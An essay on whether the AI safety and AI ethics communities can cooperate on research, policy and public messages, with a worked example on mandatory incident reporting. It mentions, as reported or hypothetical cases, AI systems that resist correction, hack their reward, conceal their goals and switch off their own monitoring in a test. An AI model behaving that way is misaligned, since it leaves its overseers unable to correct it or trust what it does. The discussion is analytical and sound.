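# Can AI safety and AI ethics find common political ground? The case for cooperation and the objection from hype

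## The two communities and how their quarrel began

AI safety and AI ethics are two fields of research and advocacy that deal with harm from artificial intelligence. People in AI safety try to prevent AI systems from causing very large-scale harm, above all through a loss of human control. People in AI ethics study the harm that AI systems do in use, such as discrimination, exploited labour and surveillance, and the lack of accountability for it. Both groups have asked governments to regulate the technology, and outsiders can easily mistake them for one movement. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had taken a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI, said in a November 2022 talk that a few months earlier he had thought the two names meant more or less the same thing. He had since learned that the communities "despise each other", and he compared them to the rival Judean fronts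 in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*. Häggström (2024) retells the story in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and finds the joke exaggerated, though truer than he would like.

Since about 2018, researchers have proposed that the two groups work together, and critics, most of them in AI ethics, have objected to the terms. Working together can mean studying the same problem while disagreeing about nearly everything else, backing the same law, signing the same public message, or building an organisation together. An objection that rules out one of these may not apply to the others.

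### Where each community came from

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces AI safety's founding concern to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and earlier writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both treated advanced AI as an existential risk, one that could lead to human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Häggström sets out the argument in steps. Engineers can in principle build a machine far better than any human at the mental skills that matter for taking control of the world, and may do so fairly soon. Almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, so such a machine need not care about people. Whatever its goal, the machine would be more likely to achieve it by staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping that goal unchanged. A very capable machine with the wrong goal would therefore have reasons to resist correction and to compete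 with humans. "Alignment" is the usual name for making an AI system's goals fit human ones.

Longtermism and effective altruism, both rooted in moral philosophy, have influenced this community. Longtermism is the view that effects on people in the far future matter greatly when we decide what to do now, and in its strong form that they matter more than anything else. Extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, so a longtermist has a reason to rank even an unlikely extinction above most other problems. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and it has supplied AI safety with much of its money and many of its recruits. But people can fear extinction without accepting either doctrine. Häggström noted in 2024 that many estimates of the time left until AI reaches the critical level had shrunk from decades to single-digit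 years, and a catastrophe that soon would kill people who are alive today.

From early on, part of AI safety dealt with practical engineering problems and did not depend on claims about extinction. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote for machine-learning engineers about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. Their running example was an office cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that is quicker (a side effect) or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean (reward hacking). It might throw away somebody's phone because checking with people every time is impractical (the problem of scalable oversight). While learning, it might try a wet mop on an electrical outlet, and habits it picked up in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. Amodei and colleagues argued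 that one could discuss these problems without superintelligence scenarios, which they thought made the discussion needlessly speculative. They also said they strongly supported work on fairness and privacy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the problems to real-world cases to look for what the original engineering categories had missed.

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces AI ethics to different origins: research on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and their technologies shape each other. Researchers typically studied systems already in use, such as software that affects who gets hired, what credit score a person has, or how the police and courts treat people. According to *Studying People to Study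 AI*, the field gained momentum when deployed systems began to cause harms that researchers could document. Bristow and colleagues note that people in AI ethics often use "existential" for threats to the existence of a particular person or community, whereas people in AI safety use it for threats to the whole species.

The two communities also came to publish in different places, so a researcher could follow one for years and rarely encounter the other's work. The two main conferences for AI ethics, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), both date from 2018. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own. Its newest work often appears in preprints and blog posts.

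### From Google to the extinction statement

The first public episode was a fight between AI ethics researchers and Google, and did not involve AI safety researchers. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led the AI ethics team within Google Brain, one of the company's AI research divisions. With Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others, they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous collections of it. They asked whether such models could be too big, and warned that the models reproduce racial and other biases and that training them does heavy environmental damage. Google used such models for almost every English search query, according to Schwab's *Timnit Gebru's ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics* (2021). The company wanted Gebru to retract the paper or remove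 its employees' names from it, and she refused.

Gebru left in December 2020. She said Google had fired her, after she had also raised questions about its treatment of Black employees. Fortune (2021) reported that Google insisted she had resigned. On 19 February 2021, Mitchell announced that Google had fired her too. A Google spokesman accused her of taking confidential documents and other employees' private data. *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (Axios, 2021) cited a source who said Mitchell had searched company email for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. The National reported that Jeff Dean, the executive who had dealt with Gebru's departure, apologised to staff for how he had handled it on the same day as Mitchell's announcement.

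The paper was published anyway. FAccT's first reviewers had finished their anonymous assessments before the story broke, and the conference announced its acceptances on 22 December. Bender (2022) recounted that by the January deadline for final copy, the group still could not list co-authors with a Google affiliation. The published paper lists "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether", among its authors.

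The affair matters to the later quarrel because of the suspicion it left behind. One grievance that Bristow and colleagues collected from AI ethics is that companies punished people for raising present harms, and that many of the same companies now fund AI safety or at least speak well of it.

The two communities clashed directly in 2023. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which is dated 22 March on the institute's website. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. It also called for new regulators, independent audits, liability for harm, tracking of large computing facilities, and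 watermarks to identify synthetic media. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which the institute published on 31 March, explained that the institute was not seeking a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market.

More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, among them Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The text drew on both traditions. Its opening questions concern propaganda and lost jobs as well as "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity, and its first note cites the "Stochastic Parrots" paper directly above Bostrom's book. Gebru and her named co-authors on that paper accepted some of the letter's recommendations but rejected its picture of the danger, in a reply published on 31 March by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru had founded after leaving Google. The first direct exchange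 therefore already showed that people can disagree about the measures a public message demands independently of its framing, the description of the problem that it asks readers to accept.

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence that proposed no measures. It declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The centre said it wanted to make the worst risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) observed that the preamble explaining this was more than twice as long as the statement.

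Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who had written about the cleaning robot in 2016 and now ran Anthropic. Microsoft executives signed too, but Meta's leaders did not. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that people must also address the harm AI was already doing, but the sentence that everyone signed and newspapers printed does not mention that harm.

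In March the signatories of the pause letter had insisted that decisions about powerful AI must not fall to "unelected tech leaders", but in May several of those leaders signed the warning. This gave critics in AI ethics who remembered 2020 a new reason for distrust, separate from any doubt about whether extinction was likely.

### Two camps or many positions

Some writers call the result a schism, as *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) does. Bender had attacked the word in July 2023, calling such talk "ahistorical" in the title of a post. She argues that AI safety and AI ethics were never a single body that could split.

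The history mostly supports Bender. The two groups came from different disciplines and, Bristow and colleagues write, in many cases had never had much to do with each other. Amodei and Olah were at Google Brain when they wrote about accidents in 2016, and Gebru and Mitchell later led their team in the same division, but sharing an employer hardly made the two groups one community. If Bender is right, cooperation would be something new, and its proponents cannot argue that the two groups have a duty to repair an old alliance.

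Bristow and colleagues object to the division itself. In the caricature they describe, one camp cares about social harms today, sees their roots in society and thinks the excitement about AI is unjustified, while the other cares about extinction, sees a technical problem and believes the excitement. They point out that people also disagree about whether AI companies hold too much power, whether "intelligence" is measurable, and whether developers should release powerful models openly. Many hold combinations of views that fit neither camp. Other groups fall outside both, including security professionals and the accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. The political left and right each include people who take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously and people who do not.

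They also find the usual labels misleading. Reserving "safety" for extinction risk implies that a biased police system is not a safety problem for the people it misidentifies. It is also odd to call only one side "ethics", since longtermism is a position in ethics. The terms "near-term" and "long-term" fit poorly because bias will persist beyond the near term and loss of control might happen soon. Häggström, writing from the safety side, wants to drop both terms because of the possibility that loss of control is near.

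In *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural (Extended Abstract)*, Bristow and colleagues say they drew heavily on press reports, blogs and social media posts. Such material can show that mixed positions exist but not how common they are, and the claim that the media exaggerate the conflict remains their own judgement. They also concede one real disagreement, which they call arguably a root difference. People in AI safety generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build autonomous systems beyond human control, while people in AI ethics think the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Many other disagreements follow from this one, including how urgent the matter is and whether the other side is arguing in good faith.

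Some people don't fit neatly into either community. *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* reported that, after Gebru and Mitchell had gone, Google put Marian Croak, an engineer and vice president, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI. Two years later she signed the extinction statement. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, also signed it, and she and Gyevnár have since argued for cooperation on selected problems without hiding the disagreements. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a professional body, has both "safe" and "ethical" in its name. A signature is weak evidence of a person's other views, but these cases are enough to show that concern for one kind of harm doesn't exclude concern for the other.

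The labels "AI safety" and "AI ethics" are still useful in a narrower sense, as names for two bodies of work with their own founding texts and meeting places. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that research papers in one field seldom engage with those in the other. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) adopts the labels "for the sake of convenience", based on what each group mainly works on, and notes that some people count alignment as a third camp. Häggström, too, calls the difference mostly one of emphasis. One person can contribute to both fields, and knowing which one somebody works in is not enough to tell how likely they think extinction is, what they think of longtermism, or which laws they would support.

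## Proposals for cooperation and what each asks people to agree on

"Common ground" between AI safety and AI ethics can mean any of the four kinds of cooperation, and some require much more agreement than others.

Working on a shared problem requires the least agreement. Two researchers who both want to know why a model gives the answers it does can swap methods and check each other's results, even though one may hope to show that a lender's software discriminates and the other to catch a system that conceals its goals. They have to agree that the question is worth answering and roughly what would count as an answer, but neither has to support any law.

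To make a shared policy demand, the partners also have to agree on what governments should do. They have to settle on a measure in enough detail for a legislator to draft it, and each has to accept its drawbacks. They can still have different reasons for wanting it.

A shared public message includes the reasons for its demands, so anyone who signs it endorses its framing as well as the demands. Gebru and her co-authors, for instance, agreed with the pause letter's signatories on some policy but on very little of the message.

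A shared organisation requires the most agreement, because its members have to keep making decisions together. They must divide a budget, hire people, and respond to events nobody foresaw when they joined. An organisation that worked to prevent both extinction and discrimination would have to decide every year which goal got more money.

This order is rough. People could sign the extinction statement without agreeing on any policy, and a professional association that takes no political positions can have members who agree on very little. But when the aim is to change the law, each step usually requires the agreement needed for the previous step and something more.

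### Redrawing the line between the factions

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute made one of the earlier proposals. In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) argued that some actions would address both near-term and long-term threats from AI, so nobody had to choose between them. He developed the idea in a paper, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

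Baum calls the factions "presentists", who want to focus on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want to focus on radically transformative AI that may be a long way off. He finds that both groups are mixed. Some futurists want to build a machine with general intelligence. Others are longtermists, who reason that all lives count equally and that future people could vastly outnumber present ones. Baum notes the irony that the principle of equality that makes people oppose racial bias also leads some futurists to neglect that bias. Presentists include critics of discrimination and engineers who dislike speculation and regard social questions as somebody else's job.

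Baum would therefore divide people instead into "societalists", who think AI should be developed for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who think it should be developed for its own sake. To show what would change, he rewrote a passage from a 2016 *New York Times* article by Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, who had called worry about superintelligence a distraction from the sexism and racism in existing systems. In Baum's version, the distraction is "intellectual triumphalism", the celebration of AI purely as a scientific achievement, and the problems it obscures include both discrimination and existential threats.

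He suggests three joint activities. The first is to make concern for society a normal part of being an AI researcher. The second is technical research that is useful regardless of when advanced AI arrives, and his example is the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Dario Amodei said in an interview that its problems mattered for both near-term and long-term systems, and that people from both factions had praised it. The third is policy work on today's AI, which teaches lawyers and officials about the technology. They will need that knowledge if much more advanced systems arrive.

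Most of this is work on shared problems, and Baum asks people to agree on little. He mentions that lawmakers could phrase rules generally enough to survive technical change, for example "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". Hardly anyone would oppose such a rule, but it would settle few disputes. The societalist label has the same problem. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they pursue advanced AI "for the benefit of humanity". By their own account, then, both companies would be societalists too.

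Baum's tactical advice might also put off the people he hopes to win over. He recommends emphasising near-term issues because they are easier to sell to AI researchers, and he expects some who join for near-term reasons to come to care about distant generations. Baum considers this a gain for everyone, but critics could fairly call it a plan to recruit people to longtermism.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, ask for less. They think it is a mistake to treat near- and long-term issues as disconnected, and want researchers on each to take the other's work seriously. In their view, people who worry about the long term should look at present issues because the research directions, policies and collaborations that form now could shape what happens later. People who work on immediate problems could use the other group's forecasts and contingency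 planning. Nobody has to adopt new priorities. But people who think the forecasts are worthless would gain little from this exchange, and distrust of such forecasts is common in AI ethics.

The two-way split itself was the target of Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. They found that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" for four separate choices about what to study:

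- **Capabilities:** the systems we have now, or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** immediate effects on society, or effects much further in the future.
- **Certainty:** well-understood issues, or speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** effects of any size, or mainly the very large ones.

All four are matters of degree, and they can vary independently. For example, software already in use might deepen inequality for generations, which would be a long-term impact of a near-term capability. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected such questions because neither camp regards them as its own, and they place most of their own work in this category.

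Prunkl and Whittlestone also show how the vague terms have led people to argue past each other. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni used a survey of experts to argue that superintelligence was not a threat, since few of them expected it soon. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied that Bostrom's argument for concern had never assumed it would come soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it is to work on the danger now.

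Prunkl and Whittlestone recommend that researchers say which dimension they mean, state the beliefs behind their priorities, and find out why other people have different ones. This only requires a shared vocabulary, which would help with any of the four kinds of cooperation. It would not remove the disagreements, and Prunkl and Whittlestone don't claim it would. They suggest that the tension between working on extreme outcomes and working on outcomes that are certain may be a central cause of the divide. Two people who define every term alike can still disagree about whether we should first help the worst-off people alive today. The four dimensions also leave out who controls the technology and who profits from it, which were a large part of the fight at Google.

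### Agreeing on a measure and leaving the reasons open

The next proposal moves from research to policy. Charlotte Stix wrote *Bridging the Gap* (2021) with Matthijs Maas, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, while she was coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI. They borrow the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement from constitutional law, where the legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed it. Judges with incompatible philosophies of law can still agree on how to decide a case. In the same way, people can agree on a measure for different and even conflicting reasons, and postpone the argument about those reasons. Stix and Maas point to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement that such agreements made possible.

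They set two conditions. First, the underlying disagreement must be relatively hard to resolve, either because it is unlikely to be settled soon or because the parties lack the time and capacity to argue it through. Second, both parties must need to address an urgent practical issue. The dispute over whether anyone will build uncontrollable AI meets the first condition fairly well, since no available evidence settles it to both groups' satisfaction.

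Stix and Maas suggest several policies that might qualify. One is to restrict technologies that let companies or governments shape people's beliefs and behaviour without their knowledge. People worried about present harms would support this because of surveillance and commercial manipulation, while those worried about the far future would support it because such tools might one day let a single generation fix its values permanently, a danger called value lock-in. The other candidates are norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules for military AI, and protection against AI-generated disinformation.

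Stix and Maas assume that a community has significantly more influence on policy when it acts together than when its groups lobby separately, and they fear that policymakers will treat quarrelling experts as just another set of interest groups. They offer three historical cases. Nanotechnology researchers split publicly in 2003 over the claims of Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, and may have lost a chance to interest politicians in the responsible development of their field. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 and set common standards for work on recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited them.

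These cases give some support to unity, but less to unity without a common theory. The opponents of anti-ballistic missiles shared an understanding of how nuclear deterrence worked and spread it among officials, whereas an incompletely theorised agreement leaves out such a shared theory. The Universal Declaration is a better precedent, though its drafters agreed on principles, while Stix and Maas want agreement on specific policies.

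Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement may be brittle. Because the parties never examined where their reasons diverge, they don't know which new development will break it. The agreement is also a stopgap, and reaching it hastily can do damage. Two groups that rush to support policy X might have discovered, had they kept talking, that both preferred policy Y. Stix and Maas also admit that their proposal assumes AI policy is urgent, which others might dispute.

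The worst outcome Stix and Maas describe is an agreement only on wording. If the parties settle on a principle such as responsible development rather than a certification scheme with named tests, they stop discussing their differences and get no policy. Stix and Maas therefore want any agreement to stay close to concrete measures. They do not want the communities to merge, and consider diversity among researchers generally good.

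Vote trading requires even less agreement. If 30% of a council wants a rule against biased software and another 30% wants one against uncontrollable software, neither group can pass its rule alone, but together they can pass a bill that contains both. Each group votes for a clause it doesn't much care about, so the two don't have to agree on any measure, let alone on the reasons for it. They do have to trust each other to keep the bargain, and neither can believe the other's clause is harmful.

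### Arguments from a common cause of harm

All of these proposals accept that the two groups see different dangers. Around the release of GPT-4 in 2023, some people in effective altruism began to argue that politically the danger is the same. The argument goes like this:

1. Nothing makes dangerous AI inevitable. AI systems do harm because people build them, give them power and put them to use, and people could stop.
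2. A small number of companies make the important decisions, with little oversight and without the consent of those who bear the risk.
3. This holds whether the systems are stupid or close to superintelligent. Companies may put stupid systems in charge of things they handle badly, and may build very capable ones that nobody can control. Even a stupid system could cause a catastrophe if a government connected it to nuclear weapons.
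4. So present harms and existential risks have the same root cause, the unchecked power of AI companies.
5. The political remedy is therefore the same too: curb the companies. Governments should slow or stop the riskiest research, enforce competition law, and make companies liable for what their systems do.
6. People who want the same remedy should form a broad coalition, whatever they think about extinction.

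Supporters of the argument anticipate the reply that governments should restrict only the use of AI, not research. They answer that research gives companies the money and influence to push for deployment later, and that a dangerous enough system is a risk as soon as it exists.

Supporters of this argument ask a lot of the coalition. They want it to share a public message, that corporate power is *the* problem, and to keep fighting the companies on many fronts, which probably requires shared organisations as well.

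The main objection concerns the fifth step. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is negligible may see an AI company as much like a car maker, whose products injure some people and are useful to many more. We make car makers fit brakes and pay for defects, but we don't oppose them overall or stop them from designing cars. To justify opposing AI companies as such, the argument needs a further premise, that they do more harm than good. The risk of extinction would easily justify this premise, because almost no benefit could make up for extinction.

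Many people in AI ethics would fill the gap by arguing that the present harms are grave and that the benefits go mainly to the companies' owners. They may be right, but their opposition then rests on a judgement about present harms that others in the coalition need not share. The objection does not apply to the narrower remedies, because someone who wishes the companies well can still want them to pay for the damage they cause.

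The fourth step also raises a difficulty for the safety side. A publicly owned, fully accountable laboratory could still lose control of a system if nobody knew how to align it. Corporate power may explain why somebody is taking the risk, but it doesn't explain why the systems are hard to control. Someone who thinks the main problem is technical could support the coalition's demands and still find its message misleading. Coalition members may also feel tempted to keep quiet about views their allies find strange, though they can learn from those allies.

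Kasirzadeh connects the two kinds of harm differently, arguing that one can turn into the other. People usually keep them apart in public debate. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, he told CNN that Gebru's concerns were different from his and not as "existentially serious".

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the **decisive** hypothesis, a single system whose influence spreads everywhere would cause an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe, typically because the system is superintelligent and pursues the wrong goal. Under the **accumulative** hypothesis, many ordinary systems would each damage a particular part of society. These smaller disruptions would build up and interact, gradually weakening society's ability to recover, until some triggering event caused an irreversible collapse.

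She illustrates the second hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Household devices are full of security holes, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse. People who no longer believe any official source cannot cooperate to restore order, governments are too busy with domestic crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

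Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the capacity to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the speed with which COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Her example shows how fast a crisis can spread, but not that the damage would be permanent, and the world did recover from that economic shock. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring and computer simulations. The hypothesis therefore remains a possibility that researchers have yet to test.

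If she is right, much of the work that is now done separately would connect, and safety researchers would have their own reasons to study surveillance and disinformation. She recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, somewhat like the control of nuclear weapons, and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

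The connection doesn't cover all of AI ethics, however. Kasirzadeh notes that not every social risk has existential implications. In her scenario, the collapse results mostly from the cyberattack, unstable markets and loss of trust, and much less from violations of people's rights. Biased software can ruin a person's life without making civilisation any more fragile. Somebody who opposes it because it is unjust may well object to a framework in which it matters mainly as a step towards catastrophe. To study accumulative risk together, both groups need only agree that the mechanism is worth investigating. Using it as a public message would require people in AI ethics to adopt the language of existential risk, which many of them reject.

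### Why Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would bridge only problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) name four ways researchers can deal with the tensions between the fields. They sort these approaches by how directly researchers engage with the other field's positions and how far they integrate its concerns with their own.

**Radical confrontation** is high on engagement and low on integration because people try to discredit the other side. It can expose hidden assumptions, such as whose evidence counts and how money influences the debate, but it can also descend into personal attacks.

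**Disengagement** is low on both. Researchers avoid the quarrel and work on their own technical or social questions. This saves time and may protect their funding, but caricatures, such as the idea that everyone in AI safety is a strong longtermist, persist because nobody checks them. By Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count, nearly all papers in the two fields fall into this category.

**Compartmentalised coexistence** brings the two sets of concerns together without a real discussion of how they conflict. A conference might have one panel on fairness and another on alignment, with no session on how they affect each other. This can hold a broad coalition together, but it can also let people give the other field's concerns a token mention and change nothing in their own work.

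**Critical bridging** is high on both. People state their disagreements openly, including those they don't expect to resolve, and cooperate on chosen problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest debates between opponents, joint attempts to make a system fail, and tests or standards that both fields design. They also propose working together on how safeguards interfere with each other. For example, methods that make language models less likely to produce toxic text have made some models more biased against marginalised groups, and a researcher from either field working alone could easily miss one of these effects.

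"Bridging" could mean connecting the two communities, reconciling their worldviews, or identifying problems they share. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue only for identifying shared problems. Connecting the communities may not be feasible, because they have different priorities and sources of funding. Forcing their worldviews together might be undesirable, because separate lines of inquiry can find things that a merged field would miss. They also limit their argument because they studied research papers, and finding out whether the two communities could coexist would take fieldwork by sociologists and anthropologists.

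They do hope that joint work will eventually bring the communities closer, which is plausible, but they offer no evidence for it. They also acknowledge that in some situations bridging might weaken AI regulation, making confrontation the better choice. They claim only that cooperation on certain problems can achieve what neither field can achieve alone, which is narrower than Baum's call for a new faction.

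Some opponents in a neighbouring debate have tried to write down what they agree on. In April 2025 one group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world very rapidly, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they expect its effects to unfold gradually, as electricity's did. In November both groups wrote a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They say that they had more in common than readers might expect, and discuss how they agree AI is likely to progress over the next few years.

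An AI-generated abstract of the essay, which is a better guide to its outline than to its exact wording, also lists points on safety and policy. The first is that alignment remains unsolved, so nobody should rely on training alone to make AI safe. AI should not control critical systems on its own or improve itself without monitoring. Developers should be open about their work and submit to independent audits, and governments should build the capacity to track what the companies are doing. The last is that the spread of useful AI through the economy is good.

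The two sides agreed on this list without settling their main dispute. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had called that dispute "paradigmatic". The group expects AI to begin a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years, and thinks most arguments about what AI cannot do would no longer apply after that. From the other side, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has a section on why a "middle ground" is hard to find. The joint essay is therefore a fair example of people with conflicting theories agreeing on measures.

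It is weaker evidence about AI ethics and AI safety, since these authors disagree mostly about how fast AI will develop and how much it will change. Whether the companies have too much power and whether some present uses of AI should stop altogether are separate questions. Many people in AI ethics would accept the points on transparency and audits but reject the one on the benefits of spreading AI through the economy.

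### A worked example: mandatory incident reporting

Transparency is easy to support in general, but people usually disagree about the details. For example, both groups might support a law requiring companies to tell a public authority when their AI systems go wrong, but disagree about its terms.

For AI ethics, the main reason for compulsory reports is accountability. When a program turns someone down for a job or a loan, she usually can't tell whether it treats people like her unfairly, because the company has the records. Compulsory reports would let a regulator see any pattern of unfair treatment, and might give those affected the evidence to seek redress.

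For AI safety, the main reason is early warning. Companies see their most capable systems misbehave before outsiders do, often in tests where nobody is hurt. If companies reported these near misses, a regulator could learn in time to act that they were losing control of their systems. Both groups also have reason to distrust a system that lets companies decide what to disclose.

So far this meets Stix and Maas's conditions. But legislators then have to specify which incidents count. The table applies three possible definitions to three invented cases.

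| The law covers | Hiring software rejects older applicants more often | A model switches off its own monitoring in a company test | A patient dies after following a chatbot's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | No report | No report | Report |
| Violations of legal rights by systems in use | Report | No report | Depends on the case |
| Loss of control over the most capable models, even without harm | No report | Report | No report |

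The definition in the top row might be the easiest for both groups to accept, but it leaves out the cases that gave each group its own reason for wanting the law. A right to equal treatment would cover the hiring software but not the test, and a rule about loss of control would do the reverse. If that rule applied only to the largest developers, it would also miss most of the firms that make hiring software.

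Legislators could include all three definitions, as in the council bargain, but they would then face further choices. "Report within three days" makes sense for the disabled monitor but much less for the hiring software, because bias is often a statistical pattern with no date. Legislators would also have to decide who reports, since the employer may have the figures that reveal the bias, while only the developer knows about the test. People in AI ethics will tend to want reports published so that those affected can use them, while people in AI safety may want some kept confidential in case they teach others how to defeat a safeguard. Every extra category also gives companies another reason to complain about the burden and an underfunded regulator more reports that go unread.

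If the parties write "serious incidents" and leave the definition to the regulator, they agree only on words, which is the outcome Stix and Maas feared. The dispute over the definition then moves to a later stage, where the companies can afford to send more experts than either group.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is one argument for a broad definition, because people can see small disruptions add up only if someone has recorded them. But she doesn't say how to decide when they have reached a dangerous level, and a regulator would need a threshold to know when to step in.

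Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's counts give some indication of how much joint work exists on public oversight, a theme that includes audits and incident reports. They classed 38 safety papers and 21 ethics papers as critical bridging, and found that 13 of the safety papers but only 1 of the ethics papers dealt with oversight. Of the 26 ethics papers they classed as confrontational, 7 dealt with it. These numbers are small, and a language model assigned the themes without an independent check. If the counts are right, people in AI ethics do care about oversight, and some of those who do are among the least inclined to cooperate with AI safety.

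Such people could still support the same reporting law as AI safety groups and campaign for it separately. Writing a joint leaflet would be harder, because the two sides would have to agree on whether to open with the rejected job applicants or with the model that switched off its monitor.

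## The objection that talk of extinction exaggerates what AI can do

Many people in AI ethics would refuse to sign a leaflet that opened with a story about runaway AI. They would say that such stories are hype, and that signing would mean repeating claims they believe to be false.

"Hype" covers three complaints, and evidence that answers one may leave the others standing:

- **Overstated ability:** someone says that a system can already do a thing which it cannot do.
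- **Overstated forecasts:** someone says that AI will soon do a thing, with more confidence than the reasons support.
- **Overstated agency:** someone describes software as a mind, or as an agent with purposes of its own, beyond what anybody has evidence for.

We can check a claim about what an AI system can do by trying the system in the conditions where people will use it. We can't yet check a forecast, so we can only judge the reasons for it. Disputes about whether AI systems are agents are partly about words, so it helps to ask what we can predict by describing a system in human terms and what we overlook when we do.

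Whether a claim is hype doesn't depend on who gains from it. Suppose a company announces that its model finds security holes that human experts missed. Outside experts confirm it, and the company gets many new orders. The announcement is advertising, but it isn't hype, because it is true. If the company adds that the model loves looking for holes, that claim is hype even if it wins no customers.

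Critics often confuse why a warning was made with whether it is true. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. David Futrelle recounts in The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that a vocal group of sceptics called this a publicity stunt, and he asks how an employee who attacks a company on his way out could be doing its marketing. His question is fair, but even a publicity stunt can consist of true statements. Coxon was also describing what his colleagues believe, and his description may be accurate even if their forecast is overstated.

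### The reply to the pause letter

Gebru, Bender and their co-authors made all three complaints in the statement that DAIR published on 31 March 2023. They agreed with the pause letter about watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed in "Stochastic Parrots". But they said such recommendations were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", which they said steered the discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds".

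"Overshadowed" is a complaint about proportion. Someone can make it while wanting every one of the overshadowed measures.

They also argued that talk of minds does damage, because people who read inflated, human-like descriptions of a chatbot come to imagine a sentient being behind the text. In their view, these readers then trust its output too much and blame the software when something goes wrong. They wrote that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders".

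The rest of the statement is mostly about what governments should do. Gebru and her co-authors wanted companies to always make clear when media is synthetic, to document and disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for what their products put out. They agreed with the letter that unelected tech leaders must not make the big decisions, but they also opposed leaving those decisions to academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and the workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the models' output.

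They also rejected the letter's suggestion that society must adapt to what is coming. They wrote that the race towards larger systems is a set of decisions driven by profit, and that regulation can change it. Supporters of a broad coalition against the AI companies, including some who fear extinction, share this view.

The statement goes too far when it says that the letter addresses none of the harms already under way. It lists the flood of synthetic media among those harms, but the letter called for watermarks, which the statement itself praises. The criticism is fairer for exploited workers and data theft. The statement also offers little argument that the feared systems will stay imaginary. Bender and other AI ethics researchers make that argument elsewhere.

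### What the term "artificial intelligence" refers to

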